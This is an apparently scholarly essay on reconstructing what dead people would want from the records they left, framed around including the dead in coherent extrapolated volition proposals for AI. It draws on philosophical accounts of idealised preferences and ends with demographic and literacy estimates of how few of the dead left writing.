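# Reconstructing what the dead would want from the records they left

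## The proposal to count the dead, and what it would require

Reconstructing the preferences of the dead means using letters, court files, belongings and whatever else survives to work out what a dead person wanted, and what they would want with more knowledge and more time to think. Historians and executors of wills have long done some of the first part. The second part matters mainly because of a family of proposals in artificial intelligence, in which a machine far more capable than any person would take its goals from what people would want under better conditions, rather than simply doing what they ask. If such a machine is to take account of the dead, someone (or the machine itself) has to find out what the dead would want, and most of them left no writing.

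### Extrapolated volition

Extrapolated volition is what a person would want if they knew more, had considered more arguments and understood themselves better. *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, an article in the online encyclopedia Arbital, illustrates the idea with a simple, everyday case. Somebody asks a friend to fetch orange juice from the refrigerator. The friend finds only lemonade and brings that, guessing that the other person would have asked for it had they known what was in there. To make that guess, the friend took a rough model of the other person's mind, changed only the person's knowledge of what was in the refrigerator, and worked out what they would then want.

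A person's wishes can be extrapolated in three directions: added knowledge, added arguments and added self-knowledge. The lemonade example illustrates the first. For the second, Arbital describes someone who wants revenge on the Capulet family but would give it up after a long talk about what revenge does to civilisations over time. The example for the third is a campaigner who wants to outlaw green shoes and sincerely believes the motive is goodness of heart, but would drop the campaign after seeing a printout of their own emotions that showed their bitterness towards people who wear green shoes. This third direction also includes some added self-control, which is awkward because somebody then has to decide which parts of a person should control the others.

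Philosophers use the term "idealised preferences" for the preferences a person would have after some specified improvement in knowledge and reflection. Extrapolated volition is one version of this idea. *Normative extrapolated volition*, a companion article that treats extrapolated volition as a theory of what "right" means, lists the work of John Rawls, John Harsanyi and Peter Railton among its closest precursors. The three disagree about which improvements to specify.

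The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky turned the idea into a goal for a machine in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004). Under his proposal, usually called CEV, a very capable AI would work out each person's extrapolated volition, act where those volitions agree, and leave things alone where they disagree. It should prevent people from being turned into paperclips, for example, because nearly everyone would presumably object on reflection, but it should not interfere with pizza toppings, because people would go on disagreeing about them. Agreement depends on how strong and clear preferences are as well as how many people hold them. Yudkowsky allows that a strong and clear preference in 10% of humanity might cancel a weak and confused one in 60%. He also wants it to be easier for people's volitions to block an action than to require one.

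CEV is attractive because nobody has to write down the correct values in advance. An Arbital article argues that if the ancient Greeks had built such a machine and given it their own values directly, they would have filled the future with glorious deaths in battle, and that a modern list of values might look just as bad to later generations. The article recommends starting with an AI that performs a limited task and leaving CEV for later, as something people can agree on in advance.

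### Whose volitions count

The proposal needs an extrapolation base, the set of people whose volitions the AI extrapolates and counts. In *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2014) asks whether a base of "everybody" would include embryos, patients with severe dementia, people not yet born, and people who have died, and he leaves all of these questions open. One option he describes is to start with the adults alive when the AI is created and let their extrapolated volitions decide whether to widen the base. He adds that the doubtful cases at the edge of that group are fairly few, so the outcome may not depend much on exactly where the line falls. That is reasonable for embryos but cannot be right for the dead, who outnumber the living many times over. If the dead were included on equal terms, the living would be a small minority in deciding their own future.

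The Arbital article argues that the base should include only living humans. It gives several reasons for excluding other mammals: if people are mistaken about how much animals matter, their extrapolated volitions would correct the mistake; animals might turn out to have horrifying preferences; and animals are not parties to the political settlement that lets the project go ahead. The article concedes that much of this is weaker for dead humans. Some of them, such as the mathematician I. J. Good, contributed to the human project, and their volitions are less likely to be alien than those of any other excluded group.

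The remaining argument is political. "Everyone now alive" is a simple group to agree on, and it includes everybody who could object. Game theorists call an option like this a Schelling point, one that people can converge on without negotiating because it stands out. If it would be nice or fair to include a dead person such as Leo Szilard, the physicist who conceived the nuclear chain reaction, a supermajority of living people's extrapolated volitions can vote to add him later.

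This seems sound as an argument about how to avoid a fight over the machine, but it does not address whether Szilard has any claim to be counted. Nor does the article rely on power alone, since it also argues for including small children and uncontacted tribes in the base, and they cannot obstruct the project either. Its reasons are partly that they will be present in the future that the AI shapes, and partly that their relatives might take offence. Relatives can take offence on behalf of the dead too, so the difference that holds up is that the dead will not have to live with the result.

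How much that difference matters depends on what a person thinks is bad about exclusion. In *Taking Into Account Sentient Non-Humans in AI Ambitious Value Learning*, Moret argues for including animals and possible digital minds in the base, and compares the standard proposal to a CEV that extrapolates only men, or only the chief executive of the laboratory that builds the AI. Everyone else's interests would then count only as far as the included people cared about them. The dead would be in the same position if the base included only the living. But Moret's main worry is what the excluded would suffer, and the dead will suffer nothing. The comparison therefore applies to the dead only for someone who thinks it can matter to a person whether their wishes come true after they have died.

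A generation might also honour the wishes of its dead in the more self-interested hope that its successors will do the same for it. In the forum discussion *What we owe the past*, one commenter doubted that this is the best way, since people who want their preferences respected later could write persuasively for that or try to shift the culture.

Limiting the base to the living also makes it depend on who happens to be alive on a particular day. A person who dies the week before is excluded, and anyone who wanted to tilt the result would have a reason to keep some people alive and not others. Fixing the date in advance removes part of that incentive, but it also includes some of the dead, since people will die between that date and the day the machine runs.

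A commenter beneath the Arbital article doubts that the living are an especially natural choice, and imagines several people who each defend a different one. Dennis, who is old-fashioned, wants equal weight for "all humans who have ever lived", while Bob wants equal weight for every creature that anyone can plausibly extrapolate. Dennis's rule would include every dead person, even those about whom nothing is known. Under Bob's rule, the dead count only if enough evidence about them survives, so a physicist with a full archive would count and an illiterate labourer probably would not.

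Leaving the matter to a later vote postpones this problem only briefly. Before deciding whether to count Szilard, extrapolated voters who knew everything the AI knew would presumably want to know how well anyone could work out what he would want.

### Why the proposal depends on records

Moret follows Seth Baum in dividing the choices that designers cannot hand over to the AI into standing (who counts), measurement (how to identify their views) and aggregation (how to combine the views into one). Including the dead is a decision about standing, but the problems it causes are mostly with measurement.

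In his 2004 paper, Yudkowsky says he had in mind a model of each individual mind, detailed enough to work out how that mind would respond to learning more and thinking longer. The model would approximate what would happen if someone could insert new knowledge into a person's mind, have the person sit and think for a year, and then see what they believed after another fifty years of growing up. He was answering the question of whether CEV would instead treat the volitions of current and historical humans as a data set and extend the trends outward. That would be much easier, because it would need only aggregate evidence, such as the changing frequency of arguments against slavery over three centuries.

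For a living person, he suggests, the AI might start from a complete readout of the brain or an approximate model of the person's state of mind, or it could ask them. No one can do any of this with the dead. (Arbital groups cryonics patients with the living, if anyone can retrieve them.) The dead leave only traces, meaning anything that a person's life caused and that still survives, such as a letter, a will, an entry in a court book or a grave. Everything specific to the person in the model has to come from these traces, and general knowledge about people of the same time and place has to fill in the rest. Records are therefore the central difficulty, because an AI could be very good at predicting how minds change under reflection and still get a dead person wrong by starting from the wrong mind.

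Bostrom describes a proposal by the AI researcher Paul Christiano for specifying a living person's mind without scanning the whole brain. Researchers would use brain imaging and other measurements to collect gigabytes of data on the person's inputs and outputs, then define the mind as the simplest mathematical model that accounts for all of it. A correspondence is also, in a way, a record of inputs and outputs. But a lifetime of letters comes to a few megabytes of text, the writer chose what went into it, and nobody can collect more after the writer dies, so a great many different minds would fit the record.

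Yudkowsky softens the demand in his answer by writing that many fine details of an individual may not matter, because they only add to what he calls spread or would never agree with the rest of humanity anyway. Spread is his word for unpredictability in an extrapolated volition, and it covers facts that are definite but unknown, so the scheme already allows for missing records. If the system works as he intends, a person about whom the AI knows little gets an uncertain volition rather than a false one, and the AI does not guess where the uncertainty is too great. Bostrom also reads the proposal as saying that the AI should act on a feature of the extrapolation only when it can predict that feature with fairly high confidence.

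This is a good safeguard, but it could mean that counting the dead changes nothing. Bostrom's example of what an AI could safely predict is that people would not wish for everyone to be in constant agony. That prediction is as safe for an ancient farmer as for a modern physicist, but the living already share this wish. Including the dead changes the outcome only where they would want something different from the living, or want it more strongly. On those questions, general knowledge of human beings helps least and evidence about the particular person is most needed.

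### Stated, actual and idealised preferences

Even a good record does not contain a person's extrapolated volition. A simple example from Yudkowsky helps show what it does contain. Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A because he believes the diamond is there, but it is in box B. His stated preference is for box A, his actual preference is for the diamond, and his idealised preference, the one he would have if he knew where the diamond was, is for box B.

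Now suppose that Fred is dead and only a note reading "I want box A" survives. A reader must first infer why Fred wanted box A, which the note alone does not settle, since he might have liked the box itself. From that, the reader must infer what Fred would have chosen with better information, which requires knowing things about the boxes that Fred did not. The first inference recovers the starting values, which are the values and beliefs a person actually had and from which extrapolation begins. An error in them affects every later step.

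A darker example in the same paper shows how much a statement can hide. Fred decides to kill Steve, saying that Steve hurts people and has to be stopped. An AI that can look into Fred's mind finds that he hates Steve and that his explanation is a rationalisation, but also that he believes hatred never justifies killing and hopes to become someone who hates nobody. Yudkowsky concludes that the killing is no part of Fred's volition. Each step towards that conclusion used access to Fred's mind. A historian with Fred's letters would have his explanation, and perhaps a neighbour's remark that the two men did not get on, and might well conclude that Fred was stern and public-spirited.

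### One person, a group or a whole period

"What the dead would want" can refer to targets of quite different difficulty.

- **One person.** The reconstruction should match what this individual would want, including where they were unlike everyone around them.
- **A group**, such as the members of a religious order or the tenants of an estate. Here the aim is to find what members shared and how far they differed. An estimate can be accurate about the group while being wrong about many of the people in it.
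- **Everyone who lived in a period.** This includes all the people who left no trace, so the investigator has to judge how they differed from the people who did.

CEV, as Yudkowsky describes it, begins with individuals but acts on agreement among them, which he thinks may be easier to predict than individual views. He imagines an AI that is 99% confident that between 78% and 82% of people would, on full extrapolation, accept some proposition, though it could not predict individuals nearly so reliably. Opinion polls have the same property. But he was writing about a living population, any member of which the AI could in principle examine. For a past population, the only sample is whatever records happened to survive.

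Much of the recent experimental work on this uses language models, which are computer programs that learn from a large body of text to predict which words come next and can therefore write answers to questions.

This report will test the methods on three people. Szilard, who died in 1964, left a large archive. Menocchio was a miller in sixteenth-century Friuli, now part of north-eastern Italy. Historians know his opinions because the Inquisition tried him for heresy. The third is a farmer who lived around 3000 BCE and left nothing that anyone can identify as theirs.

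## Choosing which idealised preferences to reconstruct

Suppose two investigators have the full record of Menocchio's trial and want to know whether, on reflection, he would have wanted the Church to give up its property. One imagines him with ten more years to think and every book on sale in Venice in his lifetime, while the other imagines him with a modern education in history, economics and astronomy. They could easily reach opposite answers. Rereading the trial record would not help, because they disagree about which idealised version of Menocchio to consult, not about what he said or believed. Until they choose a version, no document can count as evidence for or against either answer.

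### Two inputs

It helps to write the reconstruction as a function of two inputs:

W = F(s, c)

Here s is the person's starting values, c is the set of improving conditions (what they learn, how long they think, what they get to experience), W is the resulting idealised preferences, and F is the process by which this person would change under those conditions. Yudkowsky describes the same arrangement for his AI, which takes what it knows about Fred's mind, adds other knowledge, such as which box holds the diamond, does "something complicated" with them, and produces a reading of Fred's volition. He calls the complicated part the dynamic, and points out that the name guarantees nothing, since somebody could replace Fred with a potted plant, decode the waving of its leaves, and call that a dynamic too.

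Records are mainly evidence of what a person valued at a particular time. A letter may show what Szilard valued in 1945, for example. But whoever runs the reconstruction has to choose whether to idealise his preferences using everything known today or only what was known when he died, because no letter could show which is right.

Records have some bearing on the rest. How a person took criticism, or how hard they found it to drop an old belief, is evidence about F. People also have views about c. Yudkowsky wants a person's volition to draw only on desires the person would want it to draw on, so it would matter if a dead woman's letters showed that she distrusted clever arguments and did not want her faith subjected to them. But her letters settle the matter only if someone has already decided to let people set their own conditions.

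CEV defines c loosely, as more knowledge, more argument and more self-knowledge. Philosophers working on value and on reasons for action have defined it more exactly, but they disagree on the definition.

### Three accounts of the improving conditions

Railton (1986), in *Moral Realism*, sets the most demanding conditions. He imagines A+, a version of a person A who has complete and vivid knowledge of himself and his surroundings, unlimited powers of thought and imagination, and faultless reasoning about means and ends. On his account, what is good for A is what A+ would want A to want if A+ were about to find himself in A's place.

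The question is indirect because A+ has different needs from A. In *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV*, Luke Muehlhauser and the pseudonymous crazy88 give the example of someone who wants to see a film and should look up the times. The fully informed version of that person already knows the times, so he doesn't want to look them up, but he would still advise his less informed self to do so.

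Railton's example is Lonnie, a traveller who feels wretched in a foreign country and craves a glass of milk. He is dehydrated without knowing it, and milk would make him worse. Lonnie-Plus, who knows this and also knows how little Lonnie will enjoy clear liquids, would want Lonnie to want them anyway. This advice is correct because of a set of facts about Lonnie's body, his tastes and the available drinks. Railton calls these facts the reduction basis, and Lonnie-Plus only recognises them.

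Railton's account is useful for the dead because, as he adds in a note, something is good for a person at a given time only if the reduction basis exists at that time. What was good for Menocchio on a particular day in 1584 therefore depends on how things stood with him that day. His death did not make the answer less definite, though it may have made it impossible to find. Railton also does not expect full information to make everyone alike. He does not assume that people share the same basic interests, and he accepts that some might turn out to need things that others find repulsive, so an idealised inquisitor might still want heretics punished.

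Railton's account fits CEV badly in one respect, because A+ advises A about A's own situation. A fully informed Szilard could tell the Szilard of 1950 how to live in 1950, but the machine has to estimate what he would want done with a future he never saw. Anyone who uses Railton's adviser for this purpose has to ask A+ about that future instead.

Lewis (1989) proposes a narrower idealisation in *Dispositional theories of value*. He holds that a thing is a value if and only if we would tend to value it under ideal conditions. To value a thing, in his view, is to want to want it, and conditions are ideal when a person has the fullest possible imaginative acquaintance with the thing, meaning that they picture as completely as they can what it would be like for it to come about. Knowing every relevant fact is not enough, since Menocchio might learn all the statistics of a country without an established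 church and still have no idea what living there was like. If "we" refers to people now alive, the formula gives their values. To get Menocchio's, the investigator must put him, or people disposed as he was, in their place.

Bernard Williams's *Internal and external reasons* (1981) is about reasons for action rather than a person's good, but it sets a limit on change that the other two do not. Williams argues that people have reason to do only what connects with their existing motives, which include desires, loyalties, projects, habits of judgement and patterns of emotional reaction. False beliefs do not give people reasons, so a man who wants a gin and tonic and mistakes petrol for gin has no reason to drink the petrol. Deliberation can also change the motives themselves. A person may work out how to fit two aims together, decide which of two conflicting aims matters more, or picture an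 outcome so concretely that they stop wanting it. Williams later described the required connection as a sound deliberative route from the motives a person already has.

Williams's test case is Owen Wingrave, a character in a Henry James story whose family insists that he join the army because all his male ancestors were soldiers. Owen hates everything about military life. Williams thinks the family is wrong to say that Owen has a reason to enlist if no deliberation starting from his own motives would lead him to do so.

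Under Williams's limit, an investigator cannot include concern for animal suffering in Menocchio's volition just because the investigator feels sure that any well-informed person would come to care about it. The investigator has to name something Menocchio already cared about and show how it would lead him to care about animal suffering. Evidence about his starting values is therefore needed to establish both what those values were and how far they could change.

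Williams adds a complication that matters a lot for the oldest cases. He thinks that when someone doesn't know a fact, we say they have a reason to act on it only if the fact is fairly close to hand. Otherwise we say only that they would have a reason if they knew. Suppose the farmer of 3000 BCE had a child who was falling ill from bad water. The farmer clearly has a motive to save the child, but the fact that boiling the water would help is very remote. Williams leaves open how close a fact must be.

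### Objections to the informed adviser

David Sobel criticised accounts like Railton's in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994), and Connie Rosati did so in another paper a year later. Most of their objections apply to anyone, living or dead, but some become much more serious as time passes.

The central difficulty Sobel raises is that an adviser has to compare lives. He holds that a person can judge some lives only by experiencing them, and that experiencing one life can make them unfit to judge another. An adviser who lived them one after another would carry the experience of earlier lives into later ones. So Sobel considers an adviser who forgets each life before starting the next and recovers all the memories at the end. But suddenly remembering a life, from a changed point of view, may be very different from having lived it, and the procedure might drive the adviser mad.

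In *Against utilitarianism*, a forum post that analyses Sobel's argument step by step, gwern replies that the whole argument depends on the premise that the adviser must never err. Without that premise, incomplete information and occasional self-contradiction are tolerable. This reply works well for CEV because, as Muehlhauser and crazy88 point out, an AI needs only a reasonably accurate way of finding out what someone values, whereas a philosopher defining value needs the right answer in every case. Yudkowsky, in a comment on *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV*, also doubts that living a life is always the best way to judge it. A version of him addicted to heroin would think heroin an excellent idea, and he does not want that opinion counted.

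The dead will not lead any of the lives in question, which removes part of the problem. But they would be judging how other people should live, so they would still need to understand lives very unlike their own. Szilard would find much of the present familiar, while the farmer would have to understand cities, schooling and wage labour before having any preference about them.

Sobel also objects that the adviser, used to knowing far more, might see the ordinary person as we would see ourselves after severe brain damage, and conclude that the person would be better off dead. Yudkowsky attributes this to the human habit of judging outcomes as gains or losses relative to one's current position, and weighing losses a little over twice as heavily as gains. He would convert such judgements into judgements of the outcomes themselves before consulting the adviser. The conclusion that someone would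 be better off dead is irrelevant if they have already died, but a highly educated version of the farmer might similarly despise the farmer's attachments and ignore them.

The order of learning is a separate problem. Railton suggests that a large change of belief can be broken into small ones, each fairly predictable, so that a chain of modest predictions might lead all the way to A+. He concedes that this works only if the order makes no difference in the end, which is "admittedly, a big 'if'". Menocchio might end with less respect for the Church if he learned that the earth goes round the sun before he learned about the wars of religion that followed his death. Learning about the wars first might persuade him that open dissent causes too many deaths. Ten such lessons can come in 3,628,800 different orders. This objection does get stronger the longer ago someone died, because they have more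 to catch up on. Railton also warns that giving people information can disturb the preferences one hopes to observe. With the living, an investigator can at least try two orders on two similar people and compare the results.

Muehlhauser and crazy88 suggest a parliament, adapted from Bostrom, in which the AI simulates many versions of one person, extrapolated along different paths, and lets some of them vote and trade. They note that seats would need to be allocated carefully if most paths led to madness. Another commenter asked why a parliament should settle disagreements inside one person when nobody accepts it as the final answer to disagreements between people. A parliament does make order effects visible. The AI can treat Menocchio's volition as uncertain where his versions disagree, and conclude that the order did not matter where they agree.

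According to Norlin's (1995) review of her paper, Rosati objects that a person's good must connect with what that person cares about, and that a fully informed adviser may care about other things. For example, to understand how much a blunt woman hurts her friends, her adviser must feel for them. If the woman lacks that sympathy, she has no more reason to heed the adviser than someone who hates chocolate has to order a chocolate pie because an imaginary chocolate-loving self would want it. Rosati also doubts that such an adviser is possible. To appreciate a life of sympathy and a life of determined obtuseness equally well, the adviser would have to change so completely between them that it would have no settled personality with which to prefer either.

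Beaulieu (1997) answers part of this by counting personal ideals among a person's motives. If the blunt woman wishes she were kinder, the sympathetic adviser is developing something already in her. A diary might show whether she had such a wish.

Norlin observes that Rosati's arguments apply only to accounts in which "full information" means everything there is to know about the options. An account that meant everything the person was capable of knowing might avoid them. For the dead, though, that phrase is ambiguous. It could mean what Menocchio could have learned in his village, or what he could have learned from a patient modern teacher. These are the two Menocchios the investigators began with. gwern reports an objection to the narrower reading from the philosopher Don Loeb, who thinks that limiting people to the science of their own day makes their good implausibly relative. Menocchio's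 idealised preferences would then rest on sixteenth-century medicine, and if he wanted a cure, he would still want to be bled, which is the same kind of error as mistaking petrol for gin.

Of all these objections, the one about recognition grows most with time. Yudkowsky offers a rough scale for it called distance. At short distance, a person would readily agree with their extrapolated volition once somebody explained it. At medium distance, they would need long education and argument before it seemed obvious. At long distance, they would find it incomprehensible. He imagines Fred as a hunter-gatherer who has never heard of AI, and asks whether that Fred would recognise the later Fred who had learned enough to design one. Yet he thinks some of Fred's existing wishes already apply, since Fred would not want a machine to turn the solar system into paperclips, even without knowing what a paperclip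 is.

His remedy builds on his rule that volitions should block an action more easily than they require one. The more distant the self, the greater this difference should be. If our remote future selves attached a huge value to cheesecake for reasons we could not follow, that would be a poor reason to fill the world with cheesecake, but a decent reason not to destroy the cheesecakes we have. Nearly every specific positive wish of an idealised farmer would come from a very distant self, so under this rule the farmer's preferences would serve mostly to block actions.

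### Which stage of life supplies the starting values

The values in s are those a person holds at a particular time, and people change. Each moment of a life therefore yields its own idealised self, and these selves may give conflicting advice, which Sobel calls the problem of too many voices. Picking one moment seems arbitrary, averaging the selves' advice requires weights that nobody knows how to set, and we would need an argument to show that the selves all agree.

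For a living person, present preferences are an obvious default. For the dead, the nearest substitute is the preferences they held at the end of life, much as courts enforce a person's last valid will. People have the most experience by then, but they are also often ill and sometimes afraid. The Inquisition tried Menocchio in 1584, made him renounce his opinions and imprisoned him, then tried him again in 1599. An investigator who used only his statements from after he was first sentenced would have to decide how much they had changed because he had changed his mind, and how much because he feared punishment.

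Some differences between stages matter less than they seem to. In 1939 Szilard pressed the American government to look into an atomic bomb because he feared that Germany would build one. In 1945, with Germany beaten, he organised a petition against dropping the bomb on Japan without first making surrender terms public. What he wanted from the government may have changed only because the facts had. If each stage would take the other's view when given the other's information, the choice between them makes no difference to W. It therefore makes sense to apply the same improving conditions to several stages first, and to argue about which one to use only where the results still differ.

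Where they do differ, the parliament can seat versions from several ages. This seems fairer than choosing one, with two reservations. First, J. David Velleman argues in *Well-Being and Time* that the value of a stretch of life depends on the order of its events as well as how good each moment is, so a life that improves after early hardship can differ in value from one with equally good moments in another order. If people care about this order, versions taken from separate moments may leave out something they wanted. Second, the records may not cover every age. Szilard left papers from most of his adult life, but what survives of Menocchio comes largely from his fifties and sixties, so including a young Menocchio would mean inventing him from general knowledge about young men in Friuli. For the many people who died as children, any adult version would be invented.

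### How far a person may move from their own concepts

Menocchio told his judges that God had given the Holy Spirit to Christians, heretics, Turks and Jews alike, and that all of them would find salvation. The historian Quentin Skinner, in *Meaning and understanding in the history of ideas* (1969), argues that historians may not credit people with meaning or doing something under a description that those people could never have come to accept as correct. He criticises scholars who find a modern doctrine in an old writer because the wording is similar, as when they credit the medieval thinker Marsilius of Padua with the separation of powers. By this rule, we can say Menocchio meant that everyone can find salvation, but probably not that he wanted freedom of religion in the modern sense of a legal right to choose one, at least until someone has explained to him what such a right would be.

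In *The historiography of philosophy* (1984), the philosopher Richard Rorty defends two ways of treating the dead. A historical reconstruction follows Skinner's rule and works out what they would have said to people of their own time. A rational reconstruction treats them as colleagues who could join a present-day argument, but only after some re-education. Rorty wants to know both what the Aristotle who walked about Athens would have accepted as an account of what he meant and what an ideally reasonable and teachable Aristotle would accept.

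Rorty expects agreement only about the historical kind. Historians could come to agree on what Locke would have said to a Hobbes who had lived a few decades longer. Somebody might even find a manuscript in which Locke imagines that conversation, which would confirm their picture of Locke, though not of Hobbes. No manuscript could confirm what a re-educated Locke would say. Rorty also warns that interpreters who believe they are talking with the historical person, suitably taught, may be talking with a creature of their own fantasy.

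Idealised preferences are rational reconstructions by definition, so Skinner's rule cannot apply to the whole of F, but it can apply to s. An investigator should describe Menocchio's starting values in terms he could have accepted, and introduce later concepts only as part of c, explicitly labelled as things he has been taught. Otherwise the investigator may put a modern value into s and then conclude that Menocchio would have come to hold it. Lamb, in *Quentin Skinner's Revised Historical Contextualism*, argues that Skinner's arguments fail to support the historical method he builds on them, but this limited use of the rule does not depend on that method.

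Whether the rule also limits W depends on how much teaching someone may be given to help them accept a description. In a few minutes, Menocchio could accept very little that was new to him, but after decades of good teaching he might accept nearly anything true, and perhaps some things that are false. A reasonable compromise is to teach him in steps and require that, after each step, he could accept the next one for reasons he would recognise as his own. Every step would then depend on one of his own motives, as Williams would want. A long series of acceptable steps could still end with someone Menocchio would not have recognised, so a designer who minds that will also have to set a maximum distance from where he started.

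The designer therefore has several things to settle before opening an archive, and each choice calls for different evidence.

| Choice | Main options | Evidence it would demand |
|---|---|---|
| Stage of life | The last years of sound mind; a chosen date; several stages voting | Dated records from each stage, and signs of whether late changes came from experience, illness or fear |
| Question put to the person | How to live in their own circumstances; what to do with the future now | Details of their circumstances; any wishes about what happened after their death |
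| Knowledge added | Everything now known; what they could have learned; the best knowledge of their day | How they took in unwelcome facts; which books, teachers and travellers they could reach |
| Experience added | Facts only; vivid imagination of other ways of living | How they responded to strangers, travel and unfamiliar customs |
| Order of learning | One fixed order; many orders, with a vote | Several occasions on which they changed their mind, with what led up to each |
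| Limit on change | None; a route from existing motives; a maximum distance | The motive from which each change starts, in terms they could have accepted |

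## Measuring what survives and whom it leaves out

Szilard's papers might supply much of the evidence needed to idealise his preferences, but very few people left comparable records.

### How many people have lived

The Population Reference Bureau's *How Many People Have Ever Lived on Earth?*, last revised in 2022, gives the most widely quoted total. It estimates that about 117 billion people have ever been born, 55 billion of them before 1 CE and 94 billion before 1650. About 8 billion people were alive in 2022, so about 109 billion had died, or nearly fourteen for every living person.

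Nobody recorded births for most of this time, so the Bureau's demographers had to estimate them. They start with two people in 190,000 BCE, assume steady growth between the dates for which they have population estimates, and multiply the population by a birth rate. The assumed rate is 80 births a year for every 1,000 people until 1 CE, about 60 until 1750, and lower after that.

Critics mainly dispute the early birth rate. In a population that hardly grows, births roughly equal deaths, so the average length of life is about one divided by the birth rate. Eighty births per 1,000 people a year therefore implies an average life of 12.5 years. *How many people have ever lived?* (Random Lives, 2026) found no stable population with documented lives that short. Census papyri from Roman Egypt suggest 20 to 25 years, and skeletons from medieval Japan suggest 24. Assuming 24 years for farming populations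 roughly halves the early birth rate and gives a total of 66 billion, with a plausible range of 55 to 82 billion. Fabiano and Clare (2023), in *The scope of human experience*, also think the Bureau's life expectancy is far too low, and they list published totals from 46 to 117 billion.

The total also depends on how it is calculated. Scientific American's *How Many People Have Ever Lived on Earth?* reaches two totals from the same population figures. Assuming exponential growth between dates gives 93 billion, while averaging the populations at the start and end of each interval gives more than 140 billion. Averaging overestimates the total because an exponentially growing population is below that average for most of the interval.

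The Bureau's article suggests that its own total may be somewhat low, since early populations may have fluctuated above the smooth curve it assumes. The objection about life expectancy has more evidence behind it, so 117 billion is probably too high. A lower total also moves the typical person closer to the present. By Random Lives' count, half of everyone ever born arrived after about 1121 CE, whereas the Bureau's table puts the halfway point near 200 CE. (Random Lives' figures before 10,000 BCE are mostly guesses by an AI model, as its author admits, but they add only about 3 billion births.)

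### Who could have left writing

A UCLA coursebook dates Egyptian hieroglyphs to about 3000 BCE and says that cuneiform, the script of ancient Mesopotamia, became able to record language at roughly the same time. If the population grew steadily between 8000 BCE and 1 CE, as the Bureau assumes, about 18 billion people were born before 3000 BCE. Even when the farmer of 3000 BCE lived, only a few people in a few places could use writing.

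No worldwide literacy figure exists for most of the following five thousand years. The Society for Classical Studies' *Ancient illiteracy* summarises the historian William Harris's influential view that most people in ancient Greece and Rome were illiterate, and that a tiny minority produced the texts through which classicists view the period. According to Our World in Data's *Literacy* (2013), about 12% of the world's people could read and write in 1820, and about a fifth could read in 1870.

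Early estimates of literacy often rely on counting who could sign a court document or marriage certificate. Our World in Data's *Literacy rate* (2026) warns that such tests accept skills well below modern standards. A signature is weak evidence that someone could have written a letter explaining what they wanted. For Western Europe between 1451 and 1800, the same dataset uses estimates by Eltjo Buringh and Jan Luiten van Zanden, who inferred literacy from the number of books produced and an assumption about how strongly demand for books responds to their price.

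Many people also died too young to have learned to write. Volk and Atkinson (2013), in *Infant and child death in the human environment of evolutionary adaptation*, collected 20 mortality rates from hunter-gatherer societies and 43 from historical ones. They estimate that about 27% of infants died in their first year and 47.5% of children died before puberty.

These figures are enough to set a generous ceiling on how many of the dead could have left writing of their own. The calculation rests on these assumptions:

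- Nobody wrote before 3000 BCE.
- Of people born before 1900, 52.5% survived childhood, as Volk and Atkinson's estimate implies. For those born between 1900 and 1950 the share is 75%, since one child in four still died in 1950.
- Every adult with any schooling could write. Voronoi's *The World has Made Substantial Progress in Increasing Basic Levels of Education* puts the share of the world's population with some basic education at 17% in 1820, 24% in 1870, 39% in 1920 and 61% in 1970. Each group gets the figure for a date at least twenty years after its last births.
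- The count stops at births in 1950, because most people born later are still alive. It treats everyone born earlier as dead, although some are not.

| Born | Births (billions) | Survived childhood | Adults able to write | Possible writers (billions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before 3000 BCE | 18.3 | 52.5% | 0% | 0 |
| 3000 BCE to 1750 | 79.3 | 52.5% | 17% | 7.1 |
| 1750 to 1850 | 4.0 | 52.5% | 24% | 0.5 |
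| 1850 to 1900 | 2.9 | 52.5% | 39% | 0.6 |
| 1900 to 1950 | 3.4 | 75% | 61% | 1.5 |
| Total | 107.9 | | | 9.7 |

At most, about 9% of these people, or 9.7 billion, could have written anything. Most of that total comes from applying 1820 levels of schooling to everyone born since 3000 BCE, including about 37 billion people born before 1 CE. If 5% of adults could write before 1750, which may still be too many, the total falls to under 5 billion.

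The survival rate is also generous, because it is hard to reconcile with the Bureau's birth rate. If the average life lasted 12.5 years and 52.5% of people reached fifteen, those who did would have died at an average age of at most about 24. Using Random Lives' figure for births before 1850 avoids this problem and gives about 6 billion possible writers, or 11%.

Some historians think the usual literacy figures are too low. Yonghua Liu, a historian at Peking University, argues that many studies have underestimated popular literacy in traditional China because they gave too little weight to functional literacy, the reading and writing people used in daily life. But even if 34% of adults worldwide had been able to write before 1750, about five in six of the people in the table could not have left any writing.

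The ceiling leaves out people whose words somebody else wrote down, such as court witnesses or those who dictated letters. Menocchio could write, but most of what historians know of his opinions comes from the court's record of his answers. For many poorer people, a clerk's version of what they said is the most anyone can hope to find.

### People who died as infants and children

Our World in Data's *Mortality in the past* (2019) applies a child mortality rate of 50% to the roughly 102 billion births before 1850 and concludes that a little over 50 billion children died. Volk and Atkinson's rate, applied to Random Lives' smaller number of births before 1800, gives about 23 billion. Even if the birth estimates are right, both figures may be too low, because people often kept no record of children who died soon after birth, and small bones decay faster than large ones.

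The rule that gives equal weight to "all humans who have ever lived" would include every one of these children. For those who died as infants, it is hard to say what anyone would be trying to reconstruct. The farmer had starting values, though the evidence for them is gone. A girl who died at three weeks wanted milk, warmth and perhaps a particular person, but she had no views about property, gods or strangers that even a complete archive could have recorded.

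An investigator could idealise the few wants she did have. Railton's account works reasonably well here, since clean water would have been good for her whether or not she had an opinion about it. But the investigator could not use the account to work out what she would want done with the future.

The other approach is to invent the adult she would have become. The investigator can learn almost nothing about that adult's values from three weeks of life, and so could at best give her the same spread of opinions as the adults around her. Counting her would then only add weight to their opinions. A society in which half the children died would get about twice as many votes for each surviving adult as one in which none did, and high child mortality is a poor reason to double the weight of a society's values.

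It seems better to say that people who died as infants have no volition of the kind the proposal needs, and to leave them out of the count. Leaving them out doesn't imply that their deaths mattered less, and it isn't a reason to leave out living infants, most of whom will grow up and form views of their own. Children who died at eight or ten are a harder case, because they had friendships, fears and some religious ideas, and any age limit would be partly arbitrary.

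### Estimating how much writing has gone

Most of what people wrote has also disappeared. In *Forgotten Books* (2022), Kestemont, Karsdorp and colleagues estimated the losses among medieval heroic and chivalric stories in six European languages. They distinguished works, which are stories such as a romance about King Arthur, from documents, which are the manuscripts containing them. A work is lost only when every manuscript containing it is lost.

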